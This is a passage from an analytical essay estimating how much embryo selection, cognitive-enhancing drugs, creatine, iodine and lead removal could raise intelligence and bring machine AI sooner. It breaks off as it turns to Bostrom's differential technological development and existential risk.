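Companies now sell scores of this kind to parents. According to a reader's comment at the online magazine Aporia, the website calculator of one such company, Herasight, showed a gain of about 7 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. That gain would require a score that explains about 18% of the variance in IQ, more than the 14% ceiling from the sibling study. Better tests might account for the difference, or the company's figure might be too high. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic case for genetic enhancement, gives similar estimates of about 2 points for the best of two embryos, 6 for the best of ten and 10.5 for the best of a hundred.

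The advocates' estimate of 6 or 7 points is close to the critical essay's upper limit. The two sides disagree about whether companies have already achieved that gain, but they agree that choosing among ten embryos cannot produce a generation of geniuses. *How to Make Superbabies* says that choosing among more embryos wouldn't either.

All of these figures also assume that the best embryo becomes a child. *What embryo selection can't do (yet)* estimates that one round of egg collection with genetic testing costs around $30,000 and may yield three to five embryos, and that 50% to 60% of transfers lead to a live birth. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 55% chance of a live birth, and transfers them one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, until one succeeds. Their average gain falls by more than a third, because they often end up with their second or third choice. Branwen's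 model also accounted for eggs that never became usable embryos, embryos that did not survive freezing, and miscarriages. Using records from two groups of IVF patients and the best score available in 2016, he estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

Independent assessments of commercial screening mostly concern disease, but they bear on IQ because the method is the same. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the evidence, found that published estimates of the benefit describe a best case, which practical problems reduce. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* reported on breast cancer scores in families and in embryos. Differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. The study did not support using such scores alone in routine care and noted that they had not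 been fully tested in embryos. The harshest verdict is the headline of Live Science's *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, an article about the book *What We Inherit*.

Even a weak genetic score does better than chance, so "snake oil" is too strong a term for the statistics. It may be fair for a product that parents buy for one child, because the likely benefit is small compared with the uncertainty. As for speeding up AI development, the present technology offers perhaps 2 to 4 IQ points to a small number of families, and there are no results in adults yet because the children are still young.

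### Making eggs and sperm

Larger gains depend on making eggs in a laboratory. If clinics could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos from a simple biopsy. Branwen expected selection on that scale to raise a trait by one or two SDs in practice, which looks optimistic for IQ. With a hundred embryos, the formula and *How to Make Superbabies* suggest a gain of 7 to 11 points, depending on how accurate the score is. Couples with dozens of good embryos would also lose little if the best one failed. Laboratory eggs might make IVF much more popular too, since egg collection is the part that limits and deters people most.

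The main bottleneck, according to tsvibt, is the epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry the pattern an embryo needs to develop normally, but laboratory-made cells often don't, even if they look like eggs. Researchers would have to learn what the right pattern is and how to produce it, and tsvibt describes both as open problems. He regards choosing the genome as nearly solved by comparison. Using the polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance, he calculates that selection strong enough to move the score itself by 10 SDs would raise IQ by about 50 points. If the score explained only 4.9% within families, the same selection would still raise IQ by about 33 points.

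*Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the first live birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm. That birth would show that one round is possible, but IES needs many rounds in a row without errors building up. Branwen was confident that IES would not happen within a decade of his writing, and declined to give a date after that. He pointed out that everyone had once expected human cloning soon, and as far as anyone knows it has never happened.

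### Editing embryos

Gene editing is a possible alternative to selection. Branwen's *Embryo Editing* lists some of its advantages. A clinic can edit a single embryo without needing a batch to choose from, and if one edited embryo fails to implant, the next should be about as good. Karavani and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, had already led to live births.

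Intelligence is an unusually poor target for gene editing. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen assumed that each favourable variant adds about 0.2 IQ points and that a clinic could safely make about five edits. Even if every edit worked, the child would gain about one point. Many would not work, because polygenic scores rely heavily on markers, which are variants that tend to be inherited along with the ones that affect intelligence. Markers are good enough for ranking embryos, but editing a marker does nothing if the causal variant is a different one nearby. Branwen thought that as few as 10% of the usual targets might be causal, which would reduce the expected gain to about 0.1 points.

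This estimate could change quickly if researchers learned to make many edits safely and to identify the genetic variants that cause differences in ability. By the same arithmetic, a hundred correct edits would add about 20 points. Branwen noted that in 2019 one laboratory raised the record for repeated edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, which nobody had forecast, although repeating an edit is much easier than making thousands of different ones. He now considers his original analysis of editing obsolete and refers readers to later work, particularly a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many variants at once.

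A more radical option is to build the desired DNA from scratch. Branwen thought genome synthesis was more predictable than IES because its cost had fallen steadily for decades and it had many other commercial uses. He placed it "very loosely" between 2030 and 2040. A synthetic genome would still need the right epigenomic marks to produce a healthy child, so it would face the bottleneck that tsvibt describes.

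### When the first researchers could start work

The maturation lag adds about 25 years to all of these dates. Branwen reports that the first baby chosen using scores for several traits was born in mid-2020; that child will turn 25 in 2045. The table gives rough estimates as of October 2026. They assume that the 2033 forecast for laboratory-made eggs or sperm is correct, then add a few years for clinics to select among a hundred embryos and about seven for IES. There is little evidence for these added years.

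| Method | Likely gain in IQ | First children conceived | First of them in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 5 to 10 embryos | About 2 to 7 points | Now | About 2050 |
| Choosing among 100 embryos from laboratory-made eggs | About 7 to 11 points | Mid-2030s | About 2060 |
| Iterated embryo selection | 30 points or more, if scores hold up | 2040 or later | 2065 or later |
| Large-scale editing or genome synthesis | Possibly 20 points or more | 2040 or later | 2065 or later |

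An exceptional child might start a career at 20, which would bring each date forward by five years. Delays seem more likely, because governments may forbid some of these methods and few people will use any of them at first. The dates mark when the first enhanced people could begin their careers, but thousands of them would have to work for some years to have a noticeable effect on a whole field.

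In 2014 people could already see how to enhance intelligence through genetic selection, and parents can now buy selection among a few embryos. But the gains from this are small, and larger ones still depend on laboratory steps that nobody has completed. Selected children could speed up the development of machine AI through their own research only if it remains unbuilt until about 2050. For the most able of them, it would probably have to remain unbuilt until the late 2060s.

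## What could drugs, nutrition and cleaner environments add?

A drug that improved thinking would avoid the 25-year maturation lag, because people already working on AI could take it right away. It could also help every field at once. Technology blogger David Wood quotes a 2008 essay in which Bostrom urged people who want to advance knowledge to consider indirect contributions, such as a drug that improves every scientist by 1%.

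Better nutrition and removing toxins mostly protect the brain before birth and in early childhood, so any effect on AI research must wait until those children grow up. But a government that puts iodine in salt or takes lead out of petrol affects nearly every child in the country, including those whose parents would never consider IVF. Iodising salt costs a few cents per person a year.

### Stimulants in healthy, rested adults

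People who take drugs to think better mostly choose one of three stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. American doctors prescribe dextroamphetamine, the third, for both. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which healthy people who were not short of sleep took one of these drugs or a placebo and then did short tests of memory, attention and self-control. The participants were in their mid-twenties on average.

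The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations (SDs), where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. Modafinil improved scores by 0.12 SDs overall and methylphenidate by 0.21. On an IQ test, gains of that size would be about 2 and 3 points. Modafinil clearly helped with only one skill, replacing old items in working memory with new ones. Methylphenidate improved recall of learned material and sustained attention by about 0.4 SDs each, and had a smaller effect on the ability to hold back an automatic response.

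Dextroamphetamine had the same average effect as methylphenidate, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be anything from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. Roberts and colleagues found no good evidence that it works, but they didn't rule out a benefit.

Even the small averages may be too high, because they leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary figures, and many of those papers reported no effect. The averages also describe a single dose, since the researchers used only the first day's results from longer studies. They don't measure the effects of taking a stimulant throughout a three-year project, which might include poor sleep.

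These tests may understate how much the drugs can help. Researchers who conducted an earlier review of modafinil pointed out that healthy people already do very well on simple tests, which leaves a drug little room to help (PsyPost, 2015). When they took account of this ceiling, the benefits looked stronger and covered attention, learning and planning. If they are right, the drugs should help more on harder tasks.

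### Chess and the knapsack problem

Chess has no such ceiling, because experimenters can match the opponent to the player. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. The men played 15-minute games against a computer program set to their strength. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results. On all three, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time.

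After the researchers excluded games lost on time, the players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo in the remaining 2,876 games. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, quotes the team's leader, Klaus Lieb, comparing the gain to having the white pieces in every game and to rising from about 5,000th in the world to 3,500th.

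Leaving out those games makes the drugs look better than they were, because slow play was one of their effects. But a scientist rarely has to settle a question in 15 minutes, so the corrected result may be closer to what a drug would do for research. The researchers wanted the trial repeated before anyone drew firm conclusions.

A trial with a more generous time limit was less encouraging. In the knapsack problem, a person sees several items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pack the most valuable combination that the bag can carry. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of items, so packing well takes a systematic approach. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults eight of these problems, twice each, on four occasions at least a week apart. Each person took a placebo on one occasion and a different one of the three stimulants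 on each of the others.

People solved about half the problems, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. The drugs did make people work harder, though modafinil's effects on time and number of moves were too small to be statistically significant. Participants on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine each added six or seven moves (items put in or taken out) per attempt. But each move gained less value on all three drugs, and the finished bags were worth slightly less. Bowman and colleagues traced this to the start of each attempt, when people on the drugs filled the bag more randomly.

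Within the group, people whose moves were better than average after a placebo tended to be worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. Chance differences between sessions would weaken the link between a person's two results, but would not normally make it negative. The study had only 40 participants, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds up, it weakens the case for using stimulants to speed up AI, because the people whose work matters most to a field are presumably above-average problem-solvers.

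The trial also illustrates why more effort need not mean better research. In a short test, the experimenter chooses the problem and already knows the answer, whereas a researcher has to choose the problem, decide which approach is worth six months, and notice when it has stopped working. Someone who feels unusually motivated may persist longer with a bad idea. Extra effort is more useful when the method is already clear, as in cleaning data or fixing a long list of bugs, and AI development involves a lot of that work. So stimulants might speed up some of the engineering without producing more ideas.

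Memory could be an exception. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a small randomised trial in men, found that methylphenidate improved memory after 24 hours, though modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. Better memory would help someone learning a new field, but it is unknown whether a gain on one day's word list adds up over years of study.

Some of any benefit from these drugs is probably already part of the present pace of AI research. In surveys cited by Roberts and colleagues, between 5% and 55% of people had ever used such drugs in this way, depending on the group and on which drugs the survey counted. Caffeine use is more common still. Since the present pace already includes any benefit to researchers who take stimulants, only new users or better drugs would increase it.

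### Creatine

Creatine is a cheap supplement that athletes take to build strength. Brain cells use it to restore their energy supply when demand is high, so it could plausibly help with difficult thinking. In 2014 it was one of the more promising candidates for raising intelligence. *SRG 4* reports that Gwern Branwen would not have been surprised if it raised ordinary people's IQ by 3 points.

Some of that hope came from a trial of 45 young vegetarians, in which creatine improved both working memory and abstract reasoning by about one standard deviation. On an IQ test that would be 15 points, which is more than choosing among ten embryos could add even with perfect prediction. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) reports an attempt to replicate the result with 123 adults, about half of them vegetarian. Each participant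 took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order, without knowing which was which.

They gained the equivalent of 1 IQ point on the reasoning test and 2.5 on the memory test. Neither result was statistically significant, although the memory result came close. Eight other tests showed no sign of a benefit, and vegetarians gained no more than meat-eaters. The trial makes the 15-point result very hard to believe, but it can't rule out a gain of a point or two, because the researchers designed it to detect effects of about 7 points.

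Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Dose–Response of Creatine Supplementation on Cognitive Function in Healthy Young Adults*, 10 or 20 grams a day for six weeks had no measurable effect, but the trial had only 30 participants and would probably have missed a small one. In *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2024) pooled 16 trials and were moderately confident that creatine benefits memory. In *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2024) assessed a manufacturer's request to the European Food Safety Authority for permission to advertise creatine as improving cognition. They declined to rely on the pooled analysis because it counted the same participants several times, and they concluded that nobody had established that creatine causes such an improvement.

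In the newest trial, *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance*, Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues (2026) kept 29 people awake for 21 hours and found that a single dose limited the decline in their scores. That might help someone working the night before a deadline, but it is weak evidence that creatine would speed up AI development, since a researcher could usually get the same benefit by sleeping.

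### Bostrom's doubts about drugs

The evidence since 2014 has mostly supported Bostrom's low expectations of drugs. He had been cautious for years. *Cognitive Enhancement*, a survey he wrote with his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, had already classed nearly all such drugs as experimental.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg also argued that people who interfere with complex evolved systems they poorly understand often fail or make things worse. They proposed asking of any enhancement why evolution had not already provided it. The question is hard to answer well for a pill that makes everyone much cleverer with no drawbacks. It is easy to answer for a pill that helps someone concentrate on a dull task, because an animal that concentrates too well on one thing may overlook a predator. Such a pill changes how people use the ability they have, which is roughly what the knapsack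 trial found.

A much better drug may still be possible, but the record of existing drugs is no reason to expect one.

### Iodine and lead

Public-health measures have a better record because they mostly prevent damage, which is easier than improving a healthy brain. A fetus needs iodine to make the hormones that guide brain development, and in some regions the soil and water contain very little. American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924, and its use spread quickly. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born just before and just after the change, in places with naturally low and high iodine.

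The economists didn't have the men's test scores, but they knew which recruits had joined the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, which took men who scored well on the army's test. Men from low-iodine places were more likely to be among them if they were born after 1924. The economists estimated from the size of that shift that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. That is close to 4 points on the national average, or roughly a decade of the Flynn effect, the long rise in test scores during the twentieth century. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion put the average gain from iodine programmes at 3 to 4 points.

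Lead did more widespread damage, because it came largely from petrol and most children in the United States breathed it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how much lead Americans alive in 2015 had in their blood as young children, using national blood surveys and, for earlier years, records of leaded petrol use. They then applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each level. By their estimate, lead had lowered the IQ of Americans by an average of 2.6 points, and of those born in the late 1960s by about 6.

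A rougher calculation in the *SRG 4* discussion similarly suggests that American teenagers gained perhaps 5 points as average blood lead fell from about 10 to 2 micrograms per decilitre between the late 1970s and early 1990s, with little further gain after that. Both calculations depend on studies that compare children with more and less lead in their blood. Poorer children tend to have more lead, and researchers can only partly separate its effect from the other effects of poverty.

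### Who gains matters as much as how much

An average gain of 4 points can affect research very differently depending on who gains. Suppose that a quarter of a population lacks iodine and averages 85, while the rest average 100, with an SD of 15 in each group. About one person in 980 scores 145 or more. If iodine raises the deficient quarter's average to 100, about one in 740 does, an increase of about a third. If everyone had instead gained 3.75 points, the same average gain, about one in 440 would score that high, more than twice the original number.

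The difference arises because few people in the deficient group were close to 145, so even a large gain takes few of them past it. Iodine is no less valuable to the children who get it, and a gain of 15 points at the bottom of the range probably changes a life more than 4 points at the top. But it adds fewer exceptional scientists than you would expect from the national average. The gain also happens only once, because iodine restores the ability a child would have had without the deficiency, and more of it does not raise ability further.

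Lead is closer to the second case because exposure was so common. If everyone in a generation lost 6 IQ points, only about a quarter as many would score 145 or more. The actual loss was uneven, so this is an upper estimate of the damage, but cleaner air could well have added more top scorers than iodine did.

An AI researcher who is 30 in 2026 was born in 1996, the year the United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars. If cleaner air made that generation of Americans more able, it has already been speeding up AI for several years, and the country cannot get the same gain again.

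Large gains are still possible elsewhere. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that nearly 2 billion people were getting too little iodine, though many were only mildly deficient and would gain much less than 15 points. UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about one child in three worldwide had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The table gives rough ranges for a programme starting now.

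| Measure | Likely gain | Who would gain | When research could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil or methylphenidate | 0 to 3 points on short tests, while the drug lasts | New users, perhaps not the ablest | The same day |
| Creatine | 0 to 2.5 points | Unclear | Within about six weeks |
| Iodine in a badly deficient country | 3 to 4 points on average | Mostly the most deficient children | After about 25 years |
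| Removing lead in a heavily polluted country | About 2 to 6 points on average | Most children | After about 25 years |

On present evidence, only the last two would raise intelligence across a whole population. Each would add about as much as choosing among ten embryos, and would reach far more children. The first of these children would start research in the early 2050s, about when the first children selected as embryos would. Many of these children would grow up in countries with few research universities, so their effect on AI would also depend on schools, scholarships and visas.

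## How many years sooner would machine AI arrive?

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), a short piece for the Nature Podcast, Bostrom gave the example of a drug that makes every scientist 1% better. A single user would hardly notice. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, he wrote, science would speed up by roughly as much as if there were 100,000 more scientists.

The piece is about science in general and doesn't mention AI, but the same calculation can be applied to it. Suppose machine AI is 40 years away at the present pace, and from tomorrow every researcher takes the drug and the field moves 1% faster. The work would then take 39.6 years, and AI would arrive about five months early.

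Bostrom's calculation treats ability and headcount as interchangeable, so that 10 million people who are each 1% better do the work of 10.1 million. In some ways this undervalues ability. Adding a scientist requires another salary and desk and risks duplicating someone else's work, while making an existing scientist slightly better does neither. Some problems are also hard to divide among people because one person has to understand all the parts at once. But a cleverer scientist may wait just as long for equipment or results.

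It is also unclear what 1% means, since nobody can say how many IQ points make somebody 1% better.

### What a small gain does at the top

If exceptional people do most of the work that advances AI, their number matters more than the average score. The table shows how many times more people would score above each of three levels on the old scale.

| Who gains | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
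|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1 point | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Everyone gains 3 points | 1.58 | 1.89 | 2.28 |
| One person in ten gains 10 points | 1.30 | 1.63 | 2.25 |

The first and last rows both raise the average by one point, but the last adds far more people above 145, because a 10-point gain makes someone about seven times as likely to reach that level. Giving a few people a large gain therefore increases research output more than giving everyone a small one.

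The last row is roughly what would happen if clinics could choose among a hundred embryos and a tenth of parents used them. It assumes that those parents are typical, but early users of an expensive procedure might well be more intelligent than average. If their children would have averaged 110 without selection, with the usual spread, the same 10-point gain would add more than four times as many people above 145.

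Counting people who score above 145 is a crude way to measure research talent, though, because it ignores someone who scores 144 and treats someone who scores 146 the same as someone who scores 170. A better measure requires knowing how much more people discover as their scores rise.

### Do higher scores lead to more discoveries?

Much of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains its design. Ordinary school tests can't tell very able children apart, because most of them score near the maximum. The researchers therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam for people four or five years older. Few of the children had formally studied algebra, so the maths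 section tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

The researchers then followed them into adulthood. In the first group, roughly the top 1 in 100, about a quarter had a doctorate (a PhD or a degree in medicine or law) by age 33. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) traced 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000. Of these, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans. By age 38, 15% of them (49 people) held patents in science or technology, while about 1% of Americans hold any patent.

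*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) found a similar pattern in 259 equally able people from a different talent search. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents.

The researchers recruited the first and third Johns Hopkins groups about ten years apart, so changes over that decade might explain part of the difference between them. Lubinski, Benbow and their colleague Jonathan Wai therefore compared people within the same group, all of whom had been in the top 1% as children. More than 20 years after the test, the top quarter by maths score had done better than the bottom quarter on every measure, including doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities.

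In these results, ability still matters above an IQ of about 120, contrary to the popular idea that only practice matters beyond that point. If that idea were true, nothing in the table above would affect the pace of research. In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed the research on this threshold and found little consistent evidence for it.

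Differences at the top may also matter more in science than in most work. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in less complex jobs, such as cooking or delivering mail, the best 1% of workers account for less than 4% of total output. Scientific citations are distributed much more unequally. Scores at the International Maths Olympiad predict who will later do well in mathematics.

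### Why scores are a poor guide to any one career

Test scores still leave most of the differences between researchers unexplained. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016), a feature in *Nature*, describes an analysis of 563 people who had scored in the top 0.5% at 13. Their SAT scores accounted for about 11% of the variance in how many patents and scientific papers they later produced. Their scores on a test of spatial ability, such as the ability to recognise an object from a new angle, accounted for another 7.6%. More than four-fifths of the variance must therefore come from other things, including luck.

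In the general population the link is weaker. Wai and Brown cite a pooled analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between mental ability and creative achievement in science. At that correlation, someone 10 IQ points above average would be about an eighth of a standard deviation above average in achievement. The true link is probably stronger, because most of the studies relied on self-reported achievements and the analysis left out gifted samples. Kell and Wai similarly argue in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that research on experts often misses a link with ability because it includes too few people of very high ability.

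Interests also matter. Lubinski and Benbow compared people who had ranked in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 12 with former graduate students from leading American science, maths and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 27% of the former graduate students held patents, compared with 15% of the gifted group. The graduate students had already chosen fields in which people invent things, while many of the gifted group had gone into law, medicine or the arts.

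Of the 320 people whom Kell and colleagues traced, only nine had published refereed papers in computer science, although 68 had contributed to software. They turned 38 around 2008, before AI attracted so much money, and a similar group today might choose differently. Joseph Bates, the first child Stanley tested, became a pioneer in AI. The low share who choose AI doesn't weaken the acceleration claim as long as that share stays the same, because 63% more very able people would still mean 63% more of them in AI.

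The evidence about university posts is harder to apply to a whole population. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by one of Stanley's participants, quotes a follow-up after four decades in which 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. In the much more select sample that Makel and colleagues studied, 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university by age 40. The second group had had less time to get tenure, but the similar rates suggest that universities don't reward ability alone. The number of professorships also depends on budgets, so if twice as many people could do the job, most of the extra ones would have to do something else. Patents and papers are less limited in this way, although somebody else might have made many of the same discoveries a little later.

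None of these studies raised anyone's ability and measured the effect, so some of the able children's success may be due to better schools or more ambitious parents. Clynes describes a comparison of children who skipped a school year with equally able children who didn't. Those who skipped were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent, and more than twice as likely to get a PhD in science or a related subject. They may already have been keener or better supported, so skipping may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains even part of it, schooling matters a good deal for equally able children.

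### How much is an IQ point worth?

The patent figures allow a rough estimate of how a person's chance of holding a patent rises with IQ. An average person has about a 1% chance, and someone in the top 1 in 10,000, with an IQ of about 160, has a 15% chance. If the chance rises by the same percentage with each IQ point, that percentage is about 4.6%, or 3.7% using the lower patent rate that Makel and colleagues found.

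If each extra IQ point makes someone 4.6% more likely to hold a patent, a person with an IQ of 150 would be nearly four times as likely to hold one as a person with an IQ of 120. This is a rough answer to the question in *SRG 4* about how much better the first person would be at technical work. An extra 3 points for everyone would raise the number of patent-holders by about 14%. An extra 10 points for one person in ten would raise it by only about 6%, although it would raise the number of people with IQs above 145 by 63%.

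The two results differ so much because people of ordinary ability greatly outnumber the exceptional. If the chance of holding a patent rises only 4.6% per IQ point, the average patent-holder has an IQ of about 110. That may be plausible for inventors in general, who include designers of hinges and garden tools, but it seems too low for people who find new methods in AI.

A middle assumption is that output doubles with every five IQ points. The average piece of work would then come from someone with an IQ of about 130, which seems more realistic for AI research. Raising the IQ of one person in ten by 10 points would then increase total output by about 30%.

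### A century of rising scores

The Flynn effect is an imperfect test of these assumptions. At about 3 points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 15 points in 50 years. If the whole distribution shifted by that amount, about 17 times as many people would score above 145 on the original scale.

If output doubles every five points, rising ability alone should have multiplied output per person by eight. Under the patent rule, it should have roughly doubled it. Research certainly grew over those decades, but so did universities, budgets and the number of scientists. It is hard to believe that rising ability contributed a further factor of 17 on top of those changes, though it might have contributed a factor of two.

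This counts against the more dramatic estimates only if the higher scores reflect higher ability, and nobody is sure that they do. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, participants suggested better nutrition, smaller families and less lead as causes, perhaps at different times, and each could plausibly have made people more able. But people may simply have become better at the abstract puzzles in IQ tests. Scientific problems may also have become harder over the same period, which would hide some of the benefit of abler scientists.

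### From more talent to faster research

Besides people, AI research needs computing power, or compute, to train models and run experiments. A simple formula combines the two:

speed = compute^0.6 × labour^0.4

Here labour means the amount of research work people do, adjusted for their ability, and labour and compute both equal 1 at today's levels. The exponents are illustrative, not measured. With these exponents, doubling both inputs doubles the speed, while doubling only labour raises it by about 32%. If compute stays the same, a 63% rise in labour raises speed by about 20%, a 30% rise by 11%, and a 6% rise by about 2%.

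The formula assumes that research labour can partly substitute for computers, and vice versa. If they were perfect substitutes, with the same weights, 63% more labour would raise research speed by 25%. If they couldn't substitute for each other at all, and computers were already the scarce input, extra labour wouldn't raise it. Enhancing people would therefore multiply research speed by between 1 and 1.25, a fairly narrow range.

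The range is far wider for AI systems that do research themselves. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 16 times faster by the formula, about 400 times faster if labour could fully replace compute, and no faster if it couldn't replace compute at all. Whether compute limits AI research therefore matters much more for predicting the effects of automated research than for predicting the effects of enhancing human intelligence.

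In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a more pessimistic view about labour that somebody might hold, though he doesn't endorse it. On this view, discoveries soon become so hard to find that millions of John von Neumanns would achieve only logarithmically more than one. In a field of 10,000 researchers, 63% more labour would then speed up progress by only about 5%.

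The formula may also underestimate the benefit of making researchers more able, rather than adding more of them. Fifty extra researchers would compete with their colleagues for the same computers to run their experiments. A better researcher may foresee that an experiment will fail and skip it, which leaves more compute for everyone else. If better judgement avoided a tenth of the experiments, that would be like having 11% more compute, and speed would rise by a further 6 or 7%.

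Over several decades, enhanced people would also design better chips. If they raised the supply of compute by 20% on top of their 63% contribution to labour, the speed-up would be about 1.35 instead of 1.2.

### From speed to dates

To turn a speed-up into a date, one needs two more numbers. Call the years until machine AI would arrive without enhancement *T*, and the years before enhancement affects research *L*. If the field then moves *s* times as fast:

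new arrival = *L* + (*T* − *L*) / *s*

Enhancement speeds up only the work that remains after the first *L* years. The formula applies only when *T* is greater than *L*. Otherwise, AI arrives before enhancement has any effect.

For genetic selection, *L* is at least 25 years, the maturation lag. With a speed-up of 1.2 and machine AI 40 years away, the last 15 years of work take 12.5 years, so AI arrives after 37.5 years instead of 40. If AI is 15 years away, its arrival date doesn't change. A drug could take effect much sooner. In the table, a drug is assumed to take two years to spread through the field and then raise the field's speed by 5%.

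| Enhancement | *L* | *s* | Years saved if AI is 15 years away | Years saved if AI is 40 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for all researchers | 2 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Selection, if only people above 145 count | 25 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Selection, if output doubles every 5 points | 25 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Selection, if output follows the patent figures | 25 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.3 |

In all three selection rows, one child in ten gains 10 points. Even in the most favourable row, selection saves more time than the drug only if AI is more than about 34 years away. Selection gives a larger speed-up than the drug, but for far fewer years.

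A 5% speed-up would be a large effect for a drug. It requires about 13% more effective labour under the compute formula. Every researcher would have to gain, and keep for years, about 1 IQ point if output doubles every five points, or nearly 3 if output follows the patent figures. The small gains from stimulants were measured in short tests after a single dose.

The effect of Bostrom's 1% drug depends heavily on how one counts talent. If 1% more ability means 1% more labour, research is 0.4% faster under the formula, and AI that would have taken 40 years arrives about two months sooner. If 1% means one IQ point and only people above 145 count, labour rises by 24%, and AI arrives more than three years sooner.

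*T* is also uncertain. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be 15 or 40 years away should halve the savings from selection in the last column, because selection saves nothing if AI is 15 years away.

### Why the genetic estimates are too high

The calculation for selection assumes that the whole field's labour rises by 63% as soon as the first selected children reach 25. In fact they would join a field full of older researchers conceived without selection. If researchers work from 25 to 65 and are evenly spread over those ages, only one in forty would belong to the new generation after a year, and fewer than four in ten after 15 years.

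If labour rises gradually in this way, the saving falls from 2.5 years to seven or eight months. If most people left AI research at 45, the new generation would replace the old one twice as fast, and the saving would be a little over a year. If output follows the patent figures and people stay until 65, the saving is about three weeks.

The assumed starting date is also too early. Gains of 10 points depend on laboratory-made eggs, and people with those gains would not start doing research until around 2060, which makes *L* about 34. If AI is 40 years away and generations of researchers turn over gradually, it would arrive only about six weeks sooner, even with the most favourable way of counting talent.

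Larger IQ gains would affect the estimate more than wider use would. If one child in a hundred gained 30 points, the number of people with IQs above 145 would more than double, which is a bigger effect than if one child in ten gained 10 points. But people with gains that large could not start research before about 2065. If machine AI were still 60 years away, they might bring it forward by nearly two years.

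## Was enhancement worth having if it brought machine AI sooner?

Genetic selection would bring machine AI forward by two or three years at most, and more likely by weeks or months. How much that would matter depends on what people would have done with the lost time. Bostrom gave this question a single sentence in The Conversation, but worked through it in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. His conclusion there was more guarded: he called enhancement desirable only tentatively, and only with respect to the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

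He began by imagining an intervention that speeds up everything. It would make no difference, because every event would still happen in the same order and with the same preparation. A speed-up matters only if some things speed up more than others. Enhancement would have this uneven effect, since smarter people would presumably invent things faster, but their children would take just as long to grow up.

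Bostrom's general rule for such cases, the principle of differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin), and to speed up technologies that reduce it. Scientists often object that slowing research is futile because somebody else will do it. Bostrom replied that even if people will eventually develop every important technology as long as research continues, it still matters who develops each one, when, and in what circumstances.

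The principle provides one argument for developing superintelligence sooner. A well-made superintelligence could protect people from advanced nanotechnology, so if it comes first, they face only its own risks. If nanotechnology comes first, they face the risks of both, because nanotechnology could not protect them from a badly made superintelligence. But enhancement might not change which comes first, since more capable people would speed up nanotechnology too. Bostrom also listed the tools of biomedical enhancement among the technologies that carry substantial peril.

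*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the book's arguments, uses the principle to argue both for slowing enhancement down, because it is a path to superintelligence, and for leaving it alone, because it prepares people for superintelligence. Choosing between these arguments requires estimating how much enhancement changes each risk.

### State risk and step risk

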